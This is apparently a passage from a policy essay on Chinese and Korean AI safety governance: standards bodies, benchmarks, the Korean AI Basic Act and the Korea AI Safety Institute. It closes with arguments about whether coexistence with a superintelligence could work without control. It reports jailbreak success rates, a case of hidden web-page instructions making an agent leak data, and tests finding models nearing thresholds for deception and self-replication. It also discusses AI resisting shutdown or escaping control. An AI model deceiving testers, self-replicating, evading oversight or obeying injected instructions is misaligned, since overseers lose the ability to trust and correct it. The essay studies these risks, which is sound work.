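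CAICT paid more attention to dangers it could already measure. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated two high risk, nine medium and four lower. People with no expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced tricks to get round the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with the country's laws, policies and values.

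CAICT began to close that gap in February 2026, when the second edition of its AI Safety Benchmark added tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these subjects, and its first published results of 2026 were about agents that run on people's own devices. Concordia AI said in *AI Safety in China #26* that it was unclear when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

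### How researchers reach policy

Chinese researchers influence policy most directly by helping to write standards. On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced a working group for AI safety. A group that also dealt with quantum computing had previously covered the subject. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the new group. His deputies come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, an information security evaluation centre and CAICT.

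At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results. TC260's priorities for 2026, published four days later, covered more ordinary matters, such as security grades for AI applications, rules for chatbots that imitate people, data protection, guardrails and agent safety. Loss of control was not a separate item, though a good standard for agents would have to cover part of it.

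Researchers also work through the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its leaders call China's version of an AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. It mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike the British institute, it does not test models itself, though several of its members do. Because it is a network, the government does not have to choose one organisation over the others.

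It was founded in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris, as Singer and colleagues report. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives June 2025, but Concordia AI had already reported the launch in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), which covered January to March of that year. MIRI may have taken its date from the study by Singer and colleagues, which it cites and which came out in June.

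The association's influence comes mostly from its members. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He warned in June 2025 that once large models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people". Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Zeng Yi, who advocates co-alignment, is also in the leadership, alongside people with much more conventional views.

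Singer and colleagues trace the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who became worried about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese experts later took part in the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and some signed an American statement about the risk of extinction from AI. This made the subject respectable in China. If this history is right, contact with foreign scientists contributed a good deal to official concern about loss of control. Singer and colleagues also think the party supported the association largely because it wanted a place in international discussions.

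Having access to the state does not guarantee advisers the attention of political leaders. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* records that the association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. Four months later, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for another conference, organised by the Cyberspace Administration. They wrote about risks to human survival and proposed emergency procedures for suspending experiments and withdrawing models. But the official accounts of that conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, and Concordia AI concluded that experts were driving the discussion, with little involvement from political leaders.

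Concordia AI is one of the links between researchers and officials. In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng described it as a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. It holds safety forums at the Shanghai conference, where Zhou and Xue spoke in 2026, and it co-wrote a framework for managing frontier risks with Shanghai AI Lab. It also publishes much of the English-language reporting on Chinese AI safety, including *State of AI Safety in China*, a survey of policy, technical research, company practices, and expert and public opinion, whose latest edition came out in July 2026. Concordia therefore takes part in the field it reports on and has an interest in foreigners taking that field seriously, but its newsletters regularly point out when a Chinese policy is vague or has no effect on developers.

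### What the technical work has found

Zhou's laboratory has a slogan that fits official policy well, the "AI-45° Law". On a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, a line at 45 degrees means that the two rise together. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report from the lab, uses this principle to assess frontier models and propose ways of reducing the risks. The lab's researchers test for seven dangers:

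- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- strategic deception, in which a model misleads people to reach a goal;
- AI research that runs without human control;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

For each danger, they try to define a red line and a yellow line that serves as an early warning. In their first round of tests, published in July 2025, no model crossed a red line, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication. A yellow line is useful only if someone acts on it, and the lab cannot stop another company from releasing a model. However, its director chairs the working group that could turn such lines into standards.

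Results like these can go out of date within a year. In 2025 researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested seven frontier models on PACEbench, a set of realistic hacking tasks with several computers and working defences. The models carried out some simple attacks, but none got past a real defence such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that current models were not a significant threat. By September 2026, TC260 was reporting that advanced models had repeatedly completed multi-step attack simulations on their own and broken through the limits of test environments.

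Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitor is designed to follow such changes over time. It scores models from several countries on what they can do in four dangerous fields and on how well their safeguards hold, then combines the two in a Risk Index. A capable model with weak safeguards gets the worst result. In an early set of findings, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest index on record had risen over one year by these amounts:

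| Field | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
| --- | --- |
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

These figures track the riskiest model so far, so they cannot fall even if most models become safer. The results for individual companies are more informative. The risk from OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four fields. The risk from the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose at first and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, but the findings list no such fall for loss of control. Reasoning models were far more capable than others and about equally safe, so their overall risk was higher.

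The same split appeared in the results for the first quarter of 2026. Concordia AI reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is probably because misuse is easier to train against. Developers can write thousands of dangerous requests, teach a model to refuse them and check whether it does. Chinese developers already have to stop their models from producing politically forbidden content, and they can use similar methods for requests about weapons. It is much harder to check whether a model would behave honestly if it believed nobody was watching, and no law yet gives developers a strong reason to try.

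In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. The figures came from a new version of the platform, so changes in the tests could explain part of the rise. They probably don't explain all of it, because models also became much more capable in the same months.

### Whether the words bind anyone

Sceptics think China has said much more about human control of AI than it has put into law. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argued that the government had become cautious about AI legislation and that academic debates seemed to have little effect on it. The Cyberspace Administration had issued binding rules on generative AI, but then held back from new ones and kept its influence through the yearly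 framework instead.

Much of the legislative record supports this view. The State Council announced plans for a general AI law in 2023, but later plans were vaguer and no law has followed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that a 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI without creating new binding duties for developers. The state does pass strict rules when it wants to. One, reported in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, forbids companies to offer children virtual partners or family members. Political content has been the main reason for binding AI rules so far. Foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which others build, face requirements that Lu called "modest" in the DigiChina forum.

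Officials also reject measures that would slow development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown, which China's foreign ministry dismissed as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Later that month Xi said in Washington that people must keep AI under human control. These statements are compatible because China wants forms of control that do little to slow development. Such forms may not exist yet if Christiano is right that no current method has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence.

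Geopolitechs reported in *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that many Chinese experts believe China already has a fairly comprehensive system, in which several agencies share responsibility and companies must file their models with the authorities. They say the United States lacks even a basic federal framework, and they ask why it presents itself as the leader on AI safety. Their point about American law is fair, but it doesn't show that the Chinese system would catch a model that deceives its testers.

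China could use its existing rules to help keep AI under human control. Those rules already require testing before deployment, according to the summary of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse. Because the regulator already inspects models before release, it could add tests for deception or resistance to shutdown without waiting for a new law. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted in the DigiChina forum that Xi's speech would lead to more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish.

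China also tends to turn guidance into rules quickly, and Sheehan and Singer expect it to do so much faster than the United States. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after the first framework, and they noted that standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force by the following autumn. A binding standard on loss of control would be harder to write than a labelling standard, because TC260 would need a reliable test for loss of control, and researchers in every country still disagree about what such a test should measure.

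China can respond quickly to some AI risks, as it did with OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly there in early 2026. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March the national emergency team described how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data, and the Ministry of State Security published a "safe lobster farming manual" for users. TC260 soon drafted a guide covering the agent's use from installation to removal, and an industry alliance began testing the cloud services that host it. All this took about two months, though the dangers were mostly familiar, such as malicious plug-ins and badly protected data.

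The courts have also begun to apply existing law. Yablonskaya (2026) examined an opinion from the Supreme People's Court on harm caused by AI in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Providers of generative AI software are liable for harm only if they are at fault. But according to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developers and providers owe compared with its users. The standard is stricter for robots. Companies that sell agents therefore have a financial reason to be careful. However, courts act only after harm has occurred, which is too late if people can no longer stop the system.

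Some companies have taken steps of their own, which their competitors are not obliged to copy. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and a staged release of the model GLM-5.3.

Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of a model AI law, says the state still lacks an explicit legal power to halt a dangerous project. He rejects developing AI first and regulating it later. He wants a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. The Chinese government could probably stop a company without such a law, but the law would be useful for settling beforehand what evidence should trigger a halt and who would have to act on it. Otherwise, officials whose first priority is innovation might hesitate.

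In early 2026 Zhou's institute said its next model law should require developers to monitor for catastrophic failures, including those caused by loss of control. A second group of scholars, at the China University of Political Science and Law, called for emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. The two groups increasingly share members and ideas. But Zhou acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

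## Korea's treatment of safety as a condition of trust and industry

South Korean officials usually begin with the people who will use AI. They argue that people and companies will adopt AI only if they trust it, and will trust it only if it is safe, so work on safety helps the industry grow. The government's Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) compares itself to a sherpa who goes ahead to find the dangers. Its *AISI Leadership* states that the goal is for people to "confidently embrace AI as a reliable partner".

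The Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi), a state research body, treats trustworthiness as the broadest of these concepts. In its framework, ethics supplies the norms for achieving trustworthiness, law turns some of those norms into written rules, and safety means having the technical and institutional means to remove or reduce risks. Many English-language researchers would start instead from what a model might do, whether or not the public trusts it.

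People who value AI safety because it builds trust can still disagree about how strict the rules should be. Kim Yun-myung (2024), in *AI 안전을 위한 규제와 거버넌스* ("Regulation and governance for AI safety"), also named public safety and trust in AI as the benefits of AI safety to society. But he suggested making companies pay for harm even when they were not careless (no-fault liability) and placing the burden of proof on companies rather than victims.

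The government has mostly given safety less weight, because it wants Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers. *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* ("Korea AI Action Plan"; National AI Strategy Committee and science ministry, 2026) sets out twelve strategies for 2026–2028. They include computing infrastructure, talent, Korean models, regulatory reform, culture and defence, but none has safety in its title.

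The Korean argument that trust depends on safety works best for harms that people can see. Customers notice when a chatbot insults them, but they cannot tell whether a model has hidden its abilities from its testers. A company could therefore earn trust with clear labels and a good complaints line while selling a system that nobody had checked for deception.

### Robots, Go and a chatbot

Korea has discussed the ethics of intelligent machines since at least 2007, when its industry ministry was drafting an ethics charter for robots. Officials expected robots to become common in homes. The charter's aims included keeping people in control of robots, preventing their illegal use and protecting the data they collect.

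In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. The Korean government took this mainly as evidence that the country was falling behind, and within days it announced about ₩1 trillion for AI over five years. An AI safety researcher might instead have seen evidence of how quickly machines can overtake people.

The Iruda affair showed that a loss of trust could damage an AI company even when its product was not powerful and nobody had lost control of it in the sense that safety researchers fear. Iruda was a chatbot with the persona of a young woman, made by the start-up Scatter Lab. The company had to suspend it in January 2021, within weeks of its launch, because it used abusive language. The privacy regulator also fined the company for training the chatbot on people's private messages.

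*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a review for the Stimson Center, lists Iruda among several reasons for public concern. In 2024, Koreans learned that Telegram users were making sexual images with AI, mostly of underage girls. During the 2025 presidential election, fake pictures showed the candidate Lee Jae Myung bowing to a statue of Mao Zedong. These cases help explain why so much of Korean safety policy concerns deepfakes.

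### What the AI Basic Act requires

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, with 260 of the 264 members present in favour. It took effect on 22 January 2026. Its full title refers to both the development of AI and a foundation for trust. Article 1 combines the protection of human rights and dignity with "strengthening national competitiveness", in the wording of CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

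The main duties apply to three categories of AI, which can overlap. For example, a chatbot that assesses job applicants might belong to more than one.

| Category | What it covers | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI | Systems that produce text, images, sound or video | Tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI; label the output, especially if people could mistake it for something real |
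| High-impact AI | Systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas, such as energy, drinking water, health care, hiring, loans and school assessment | Plan for risks, explain results, protect users, keep people overseeing the system and keep records |
| Large-scale advanced AI | Models above a computing threshold that also use state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect basic rights | Identify, assess and reduce risks, and maintain a system for managing them |

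Only the last category is aimed at the most powerful models. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, gives the threshold as a total of 10²⁶ operations during training. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to reach it, and 100,000 such chips running at full efficiency would take about 12 days.

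According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all the criteria when the Act took effect. The duties closest to alignment researchers' concerns therefore applied to no one at first. The Act also excludes national defence and security. Bae and Kim criticised this in CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges* because Korea had no other clear legal basis for using AI in those fields.

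The Act's penalties are small. The science ministry can order a company to correct a violation and fine it if it ignores the order. There are no criminal penalties, and the maximum fine is ₩30 million, or about $20,000. The maximum under the EU's AI Act is €35 million, roughly 2,000 times as much. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would generally not investigate or fine companies except in cases of serious harm to society, such as deaths or human rights violations.

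*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critical article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, takes its best evidence from the ministry's own documents, which describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The article also notes that the government renamed the law's oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, which it interprets as a shift from oversight towards economic growth.

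The delay is defensible. In December 2025, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups surveyed by Startup Alliance said they were not ready to comply, and nobody knew exactly which systems would count as high-impact. Punishing companies for misreading an unclear category would do little for safety. But a grace period helps only if the ministry uses it to clarify the categories.

Lee also shows how little the Act does for some victims. In January 2026, users of xAI's model Grok could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. The Act would require only a watermark on such an image, and xAI would risk at most the ₩30 million fine for leaving it off. Victims have some protection under another Korean law, which sets a prison sentence of up to five years for making these images in order to distribute them.

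### The first year in force

In late March 2026, about two months after the Act took effect, the science ministry set up a 50-person study group to reconsider it, with panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society. By September some members had joined a smaller group that was turning the study group's ideas into draft articles, as ZDNet Korea (2026) reported in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* ("AI Basic Act study group starts drafting provisions"). Where the panels disagreed sharply, the drafters were considering two or more versions of the same article. The ministry planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of the year.

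In July, companies were still unsure what counted as high-impact AI, according to Edaily (2026) in *AI기본법 시행 반년* ("Six months of the AI Basic Act"). The first amendments to the Act came into force on 21 July. Public bodies must now give AI products priority consideration when they buy, and people who have difficulty using AI can get support. Both changes are meant to get more people using AI.

Between 22 June and 3 August, members of parliament introduced nine bills to amend the Act, which An (2026) described in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* ("From managing high-risk AI to easing labels on AI output"). Some would loosen the rules, for instance by no longer requiring a label when AI has only corrected a picture's colours. One would classify AI that assigns work to employees as high-impact.

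Two of the bills come closer to the problem of control. Kim Sung-won and other members, mostly from the conservative People Power Party, want the state to be able to designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and her colleagues would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Both bills are still proposals, but they show some support in both main parties for going beyond labels and guidance.

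Foreign companies seem content with the light approach. In October the cloud provider AWS called the Act a reference case for other countries because Korea had spent the first year on guidance instead of punishment (Sim, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, "AWS: Korea's AI Basic Act a reference case for global regulation"). AWS sells AI services in Korea, so it has an interest in light rules. Its praise doesn't show that the Act has made anyone safer, and there is little evidence either way after a year with almost no enforcement.

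### A safety institute that is not a regulator

The Korea AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024, six months after the government hosted the AI Seoul Summit. It belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large public laboratory, and Article 12 of the AI Basic Act now covers it. At the opening its director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters, "We will be a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency." He promised to remove obstacles for Korean AI companies that wanted to expand abroad, according to Asia Economy's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

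Kim is a computer scientist who has worked on security and digital ethics for more than 30 years. He introduced the Seoul PACT, which the institute calls Korea's first declaration of AI ethics. PACT stands for publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency, so human control is one of its four values.

On the day it opened, the institute also launched a consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies. Kim said they would share solutions so that safety rules did not become obstacles. In January 2025 he announced that the institute would work with LG AI Research and the internet companies Naver and Kakao to build a system for finding and reducing hidden risks in AI. His reason for working with the companies was that even they do not fully understand the dangers inside their own models.

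The institute would also evaluate AI services but keep the results confidential, according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*. Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to cooperate, since a bad result will not embarrass them, but it fits less well with the aim of public trust. People would have to trust the institute without seeing the evidence, and companies would have less reason to fix faults their customers will not hear about.

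The institute started with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30. In 2025 Bae and Kim counted 14 staff and doubted that so few could cover evaluation, policy, technology, standards and international work. In January 2026 about 30 of the institute's researchers attended a workshop with American officials, so it had reached roughly its planned size and was about as big as Japan's.

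The institute's duties cover loss of control more than its director's remarks about exports suggest. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* includes, among its examples of risks for national attention, models that could evade human oversight through manipulation and deception or copy themselves without permission. Slides by Korea AISI (2025) link each generation of AI to different questions. AI that makes judgements raises questions of fairness and responsibility, generative AI raises questions of copyright and authenticity, and general-purpose AI raises one question, whether humans will be able to control it later.

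The Korean institute places the problem "later", while some researchers already see early signs of it. Some of the institute's current work would be useful in either case. Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) ("Korea AISI and US experts discuss AI security in the CBRN field") describes tests of agents in closed environments, automatically generated prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and software for running attacks on models at scale. It also mentions research on detecting deepfakes and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

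The AI Risk Map is meant to sort these dangers by their cause, the stage at which they arise and the people or organisations involved. A leak of private data, for example, might come from careless training by a developer or from a company that later gives an agent too much access. These cases need different remedies, which a single heading such as "privacy" would hide. From July 2025, the Korean institute discussed the map with the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, which wrote in *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025) that the map would come out soon. In January 2026 the Korean institute presented the approach to American officials as a way to support national security. A map of this kind can show whom to hold responsible for a risk, but people still have to judge how serious the risk is.

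The institute has also tried to forecast the debate. For its fifth *AI Safety Forecast Report*, Korea AISI (September 2026) analysed how often keywords were connected in news stories from May to July and how central those connections were. Experts then built scenarios from the results. "AI safety institutes" was the top keyword, followed by "Anthropic". In earlier issues, the top keywords were "risk", "the United States", "regulation" and "governance". The institute warned that the ranking reflects its own interests and choice of news. The method can track the concerns of journalists and officials, but it cannot detect a danger that nobody has reported.

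In March 2026 the institute published an official Korean version of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, with some examples from members of its consortium. According to KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026), Kim said in May that an edition of the 2026 report would add 26 Korean cases on technical safeguards, risk management, misuse and ways of reducing false answers. The institute thus takes most of its account of advanced risks from the international field and adds examples of Korean practice.

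### Coexistence as an official aim

Korea AISI's *AI Safety Research* mentions alignment in a single sentence about long-term risks. The institute will study how to make AI follow human values, along with "strategies for coexistence" and ways to protect people from future AI. The English text uses "coexistence" rather than the stronger "symbiosis" (*gongsaeng* in Korean).

Coexistence with AI is an official aim of the Korean institute, but the institute hasn't worked it out as a theory. It doesn't say what kind of AI people would coexist with or on what terms, while Yamakawa and Zeng have both set out such terms in detail. The institute hasn't explained what an AI would gain from the arrangement, whether the AI would have rights, or what would happen if people could no longer switch it off. The institute's published work on agents, weapons and deepfakes doesn't depend on answers to these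 questions.

The word means less than it might suggest, because in the same sentence AI has to follow human values, with no suggestion that humans should also adjust to AI. In the sherpa passage, people choose to embrace AI as a "reliable partner" once the institute has made the path safe. This is closer to the Japanese government's idea of working together under a division of roles than to either researcher's symbiosis.

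### What Korean experts and companies think and do

SPRi told Korean policymakers early about the fears of the English-language debate. Its material on general-purpose AI quotes warnings from Yoshua Bengio and Eric Schmidt, including Schmidt's warning that AI poses an existential risk. Its "malfunctions" category includes loss of control over AI that sets its own goals, along with unexpected errors and biased results. This makes the danger look like a product fault, which suits a policy built on trust, but a system that resists its overseers might be pursuing its goals effectively.

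Jeong Seon-hwa, a researcher at ETRI, surveyed 96 Korean experts for *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* (Jeong, 2024) ("Comparing Korean and foreign experts' views on AGI safety and governance practices"). Asked to choose the greatest threat to humanity's survival, 51% named climate change, 27% nuclear war and only 10% artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nearly half thought that the benefits of AGI outweighed the risks, and 28% thought the opposite. But when asked why AGI might be dangerous, they chose loss of control more often than any other reason.

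Jeong also compared their views on what AGI developers should do with those of foreign experts. Scores run from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| What developers should do | Foreign experts | Korean experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess risks before releasing a powerful model | 1.90 | 1.64 |
| Use the latest safety and alignment techniques | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| Have outsiders audit powerful models before release | 1.80 | 0.91 |
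| Stop development if sufficiently dangerous abilities appear | 1.61 | 0.98 |
| Have a substantial share of staff work on safety and alignment | 1.69 | 0.33 |
| Increase the scale of the largest training runs only gradually | 1.16 | −0.17 |
| Not release models much more capable than existing ones | 0.64 | −0.69 |

The two groups nearly agreed that developers should test and align their models. They disagreed most about measures that would slow a developer down or take up its staff. This matches the official Korean position quite closely. A country trying to catch up also has a particular reason to dislike the last two measures, because its companies may need a sudden jump in capability to reach the leaders.

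Part of the gap probably reflects the experts' occupations rather than their nationality. The foreign experts came from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and from civil society and academic centres that study AI safety, including one on existential risk at Cambridge. The Korean group included developers of ordinary AI and people who study law and policy. Ordinary American software developers might have answered more like the Korean group. The results are also two years old, and models have changed a great deal since.

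Naver's AI Safety Framework, published in June 2024, is closer to the foreign experts' priorities because it addresses loss of control as well as misuse. Naver said it would evaluate its most capable models every three months, and sooner if their capability grew sixfold in less time. A company that depends on public trust can thus commit to looking for dangers its customers don't see. But the commitment is voluntary, and the sixfold threshold is useful only if Naver measures capability well.

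In 2024 researchers at KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university, developed an alignment training method called ORPO. Developers commonly teach a model to follow instructions and then train it on people's preferences, often using a second copy of the model for comparison. ORPO combines the two steps by raising the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one while the model learns to follow instructions, and it needs no second copy. This makes alignment cheaper for a university or a start-up. ORPO doesn't solve the older problem of people preferring a wrong answer.

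### The Seoul workshop

On 6 July 2026 the American research organisation FAR.AI held an alignment workshop in Seoul alongside ICML, a major machine learning conference. Nearly 200 people came. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) names about two dozen speakers and panellists. It identifies only one, Kim Myung-joo, with a Korean organisation, and three with Chinese ones (Alibaba, Fudan University and Tsinghua University). FAR.AI did not count the Koreans in the audience, so its account shows only that they were a small share of the speakers and panellists. ICML had brought many foreign researchers to Seoul that week, which made it easy to fill a programme with them.

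Kim told the workshop that Korean law defines safety as protecting citizens from the risks of AI and preserving trust in an AI society. He presented a six-month study with Singapore on data leaks by AI agents. The two countries ran twelve scenarios through separate testing systems, and both found that an agent can complete a task flawlessly while leaking sensitive information. Testing aimed at trust can reveal such failures. A customer satisfied with the completed task would not know about the leak, so someone has to test for leaks separately.

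Kim also criticised the use of computing power alone to decide which models need a mandatory safety evaluation. Computing power is easy to measure, but a small specialised model can do serious harm, and an ordinary model becomes more dangerous when somebody gives it tools or lets it act by itself. He would also consider what a model has shown it can do, how independently it acts, how widely people use it, which tools it can reach and how sensitive its field is. Under the Act, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations carries no special safety duties, however many tools it has, unless its use makes it high-impact. The group redrafting the Act has agents on its agenda, so it could close this gap.

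By November Kim was also arguing that a state which has announced a move to an AI society must give citizens somewhere to take their new worries (ZDNet Korea 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장*, "AI Safety Institute director Kim Myung-joo"). He added that people who have never used AI will become victims of it too. The trust argument does not easily cover this, because these people cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy a product they distrust. A policy that protects them therefore needs a reason other than adoption.

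## Whether living together can make AI safe without control

Yamakawa and Zeng disagree about how long people can stay in charge of AI, but they defend symbiosis with much the same argument. Neither sets it out step by step. In outline, they hold that:

1. people will fail to control a superintelligence;
2. a superintelligence could have reasons to keep humans alive and well;
3. people can strengthen those reasons now;
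4. so researchers should put serious effort into strengthening them.

Yamakawa thinks loss of control is very likely. Zeng makes the narrower claim that a superintelligence will outgrow any method in which only the machine adjusts.

The main objection is that safe coexistence already requires an aligned AI. A machine that nobody can stop will treat people well only if its goals lead it to, and giving it such goals is the alignment problem. If so, symbiosis would be a result of solving alignment rather than another way to make AI safe. The objection would fail if a superintelligence that did not care about people still had selfish reasons to keep them. Most of the dispute is about whether such reasons exist and how long they would last.

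### Whether control will fail

Some people who share Yamakawa's pessimism draw a different conclusion. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky favours an international treaty to shut down superintelligence development everywhere. Yamakawa doubts that humanity will halt development, and his programme is insurance in case it doesn't.

The AI immune system is meant as a safeguard in case human control fails, but its timetable has AI working almost entirely on its own from 2032, whether or not control has failed by then. That autonomy could make the failure more likely.

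A machine might also accept control of its own accord. Russell's idea of a machine that is unsure what people want has a formal version, the assistance game. A person and a machine work towards the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does. Suppose the machine has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4 to its owner. Going ahead is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine lets the owner decide, the owner will approve a good plan and stop a bad one, which is worth 3 on average. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) quotes Russell's conclusion that the machine "will defer to human control actions".

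The machine has less reason to ask as it learns. Once it is 99% sure that the plan is good, asking is worth only 0.04 more than going ahead. If the owner wrongly refused even one good plan in a hundred, the machine would do better not to ask.

In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, Yamakawa counts Russell's work on learning human values among the approaches his field can build on. Zeng and colleagues object that such methods rely solely on human feedback and guidelines, so the machine never comes to recognise the values for itself. An assistance game also keeps the person's goal fixed, whereas co-alignment requires people to change too.

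### What a machine could gain from trade

The economic principle of comparative advantage suggests that people could stay useful to a machine that does everything better than they do. Suppose a human gives up 1 unit of good A to make 1 unit of good B, while a machine gives up 2 units of A because it is especially productive at making A. If the human trades the machine a unit of B for 1.5 units of A, each ends up half a unit of A better off. This works however much faster the machine is at making both goods.

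But the human needs food, heat and land. Suppose these use energy with which the machine could make 5 units of B. The machine would have to give up 10 units of A to make those 5 units in the usual way. Each unit of B it buys from the human saves it only half a unit of A, so the human would have to sell it 20 units of B to be worth as much to it as the energy. Even if the human handed over everything they made for nothing, the machine would gain more by taking the energy if they made fewer than 5 units.

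Yudkowsky makes the same point with horses. Comparative advantage rests on the assumption that everyone's labour will continue to exist, but after cars arrived, feeding a horse was not always profitable. He also rejects the hope that a superintelligence would spare Earth because the solar system is so large. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

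Mohseni turns the problem into a general condition. People need a certain share of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. A machine that doesn't care about them will leave them that share only if it would lose more than that by doing without them. If people need 10% of the resources, their help has to account for more than 10% of the machine's output. The machine's overall capability doesn't affect this condition, because greater capability raises its output by the same proportion with and without human help. The condition depends on how well the machine can manage alone. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that machines will need people less as they become more capable.

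Biology, where the word "symbiosis" comes from, supports the worry. Mohseni's examples include *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism whose ancestors depended on mitochondria, as most complex cells do. It lost them after it acquired another way to do an essential job. The number of horses and mules in the United States also fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

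By this test, Yamakawa's suggestions for what people could offer AIs look weak. Records of games, human culture and lessons from the robustness of biological societies are all information. A machine could copy it once and then no longer need the people who produced it. People would have to keep supplying physical labour, which he also lists, but robots could take it over. At the first symbiosis dialogue, according to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, somebody suggested that AI might come to respect living things because life took four billion years to evolve. Others answered that nobody could rely on this until highly capable AIs existed. Such respect would in any case be a form of care, and the question here is whether people could be safe without that care.

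People could also keep some bargaining power if they could damage the machine, for example with the electromagnetic weapons on Yamakawa's list. In Mohseni's model, this can protect people even after the machine no longer needs them. But the damage has to stay large relative to what the machine can produce, so the threat weakens as the machine becomes more productive. This arrangement is also not symbiosis, because a machine held back only by threats would be better off without people.

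### Whether repeated dealings could keep the peace

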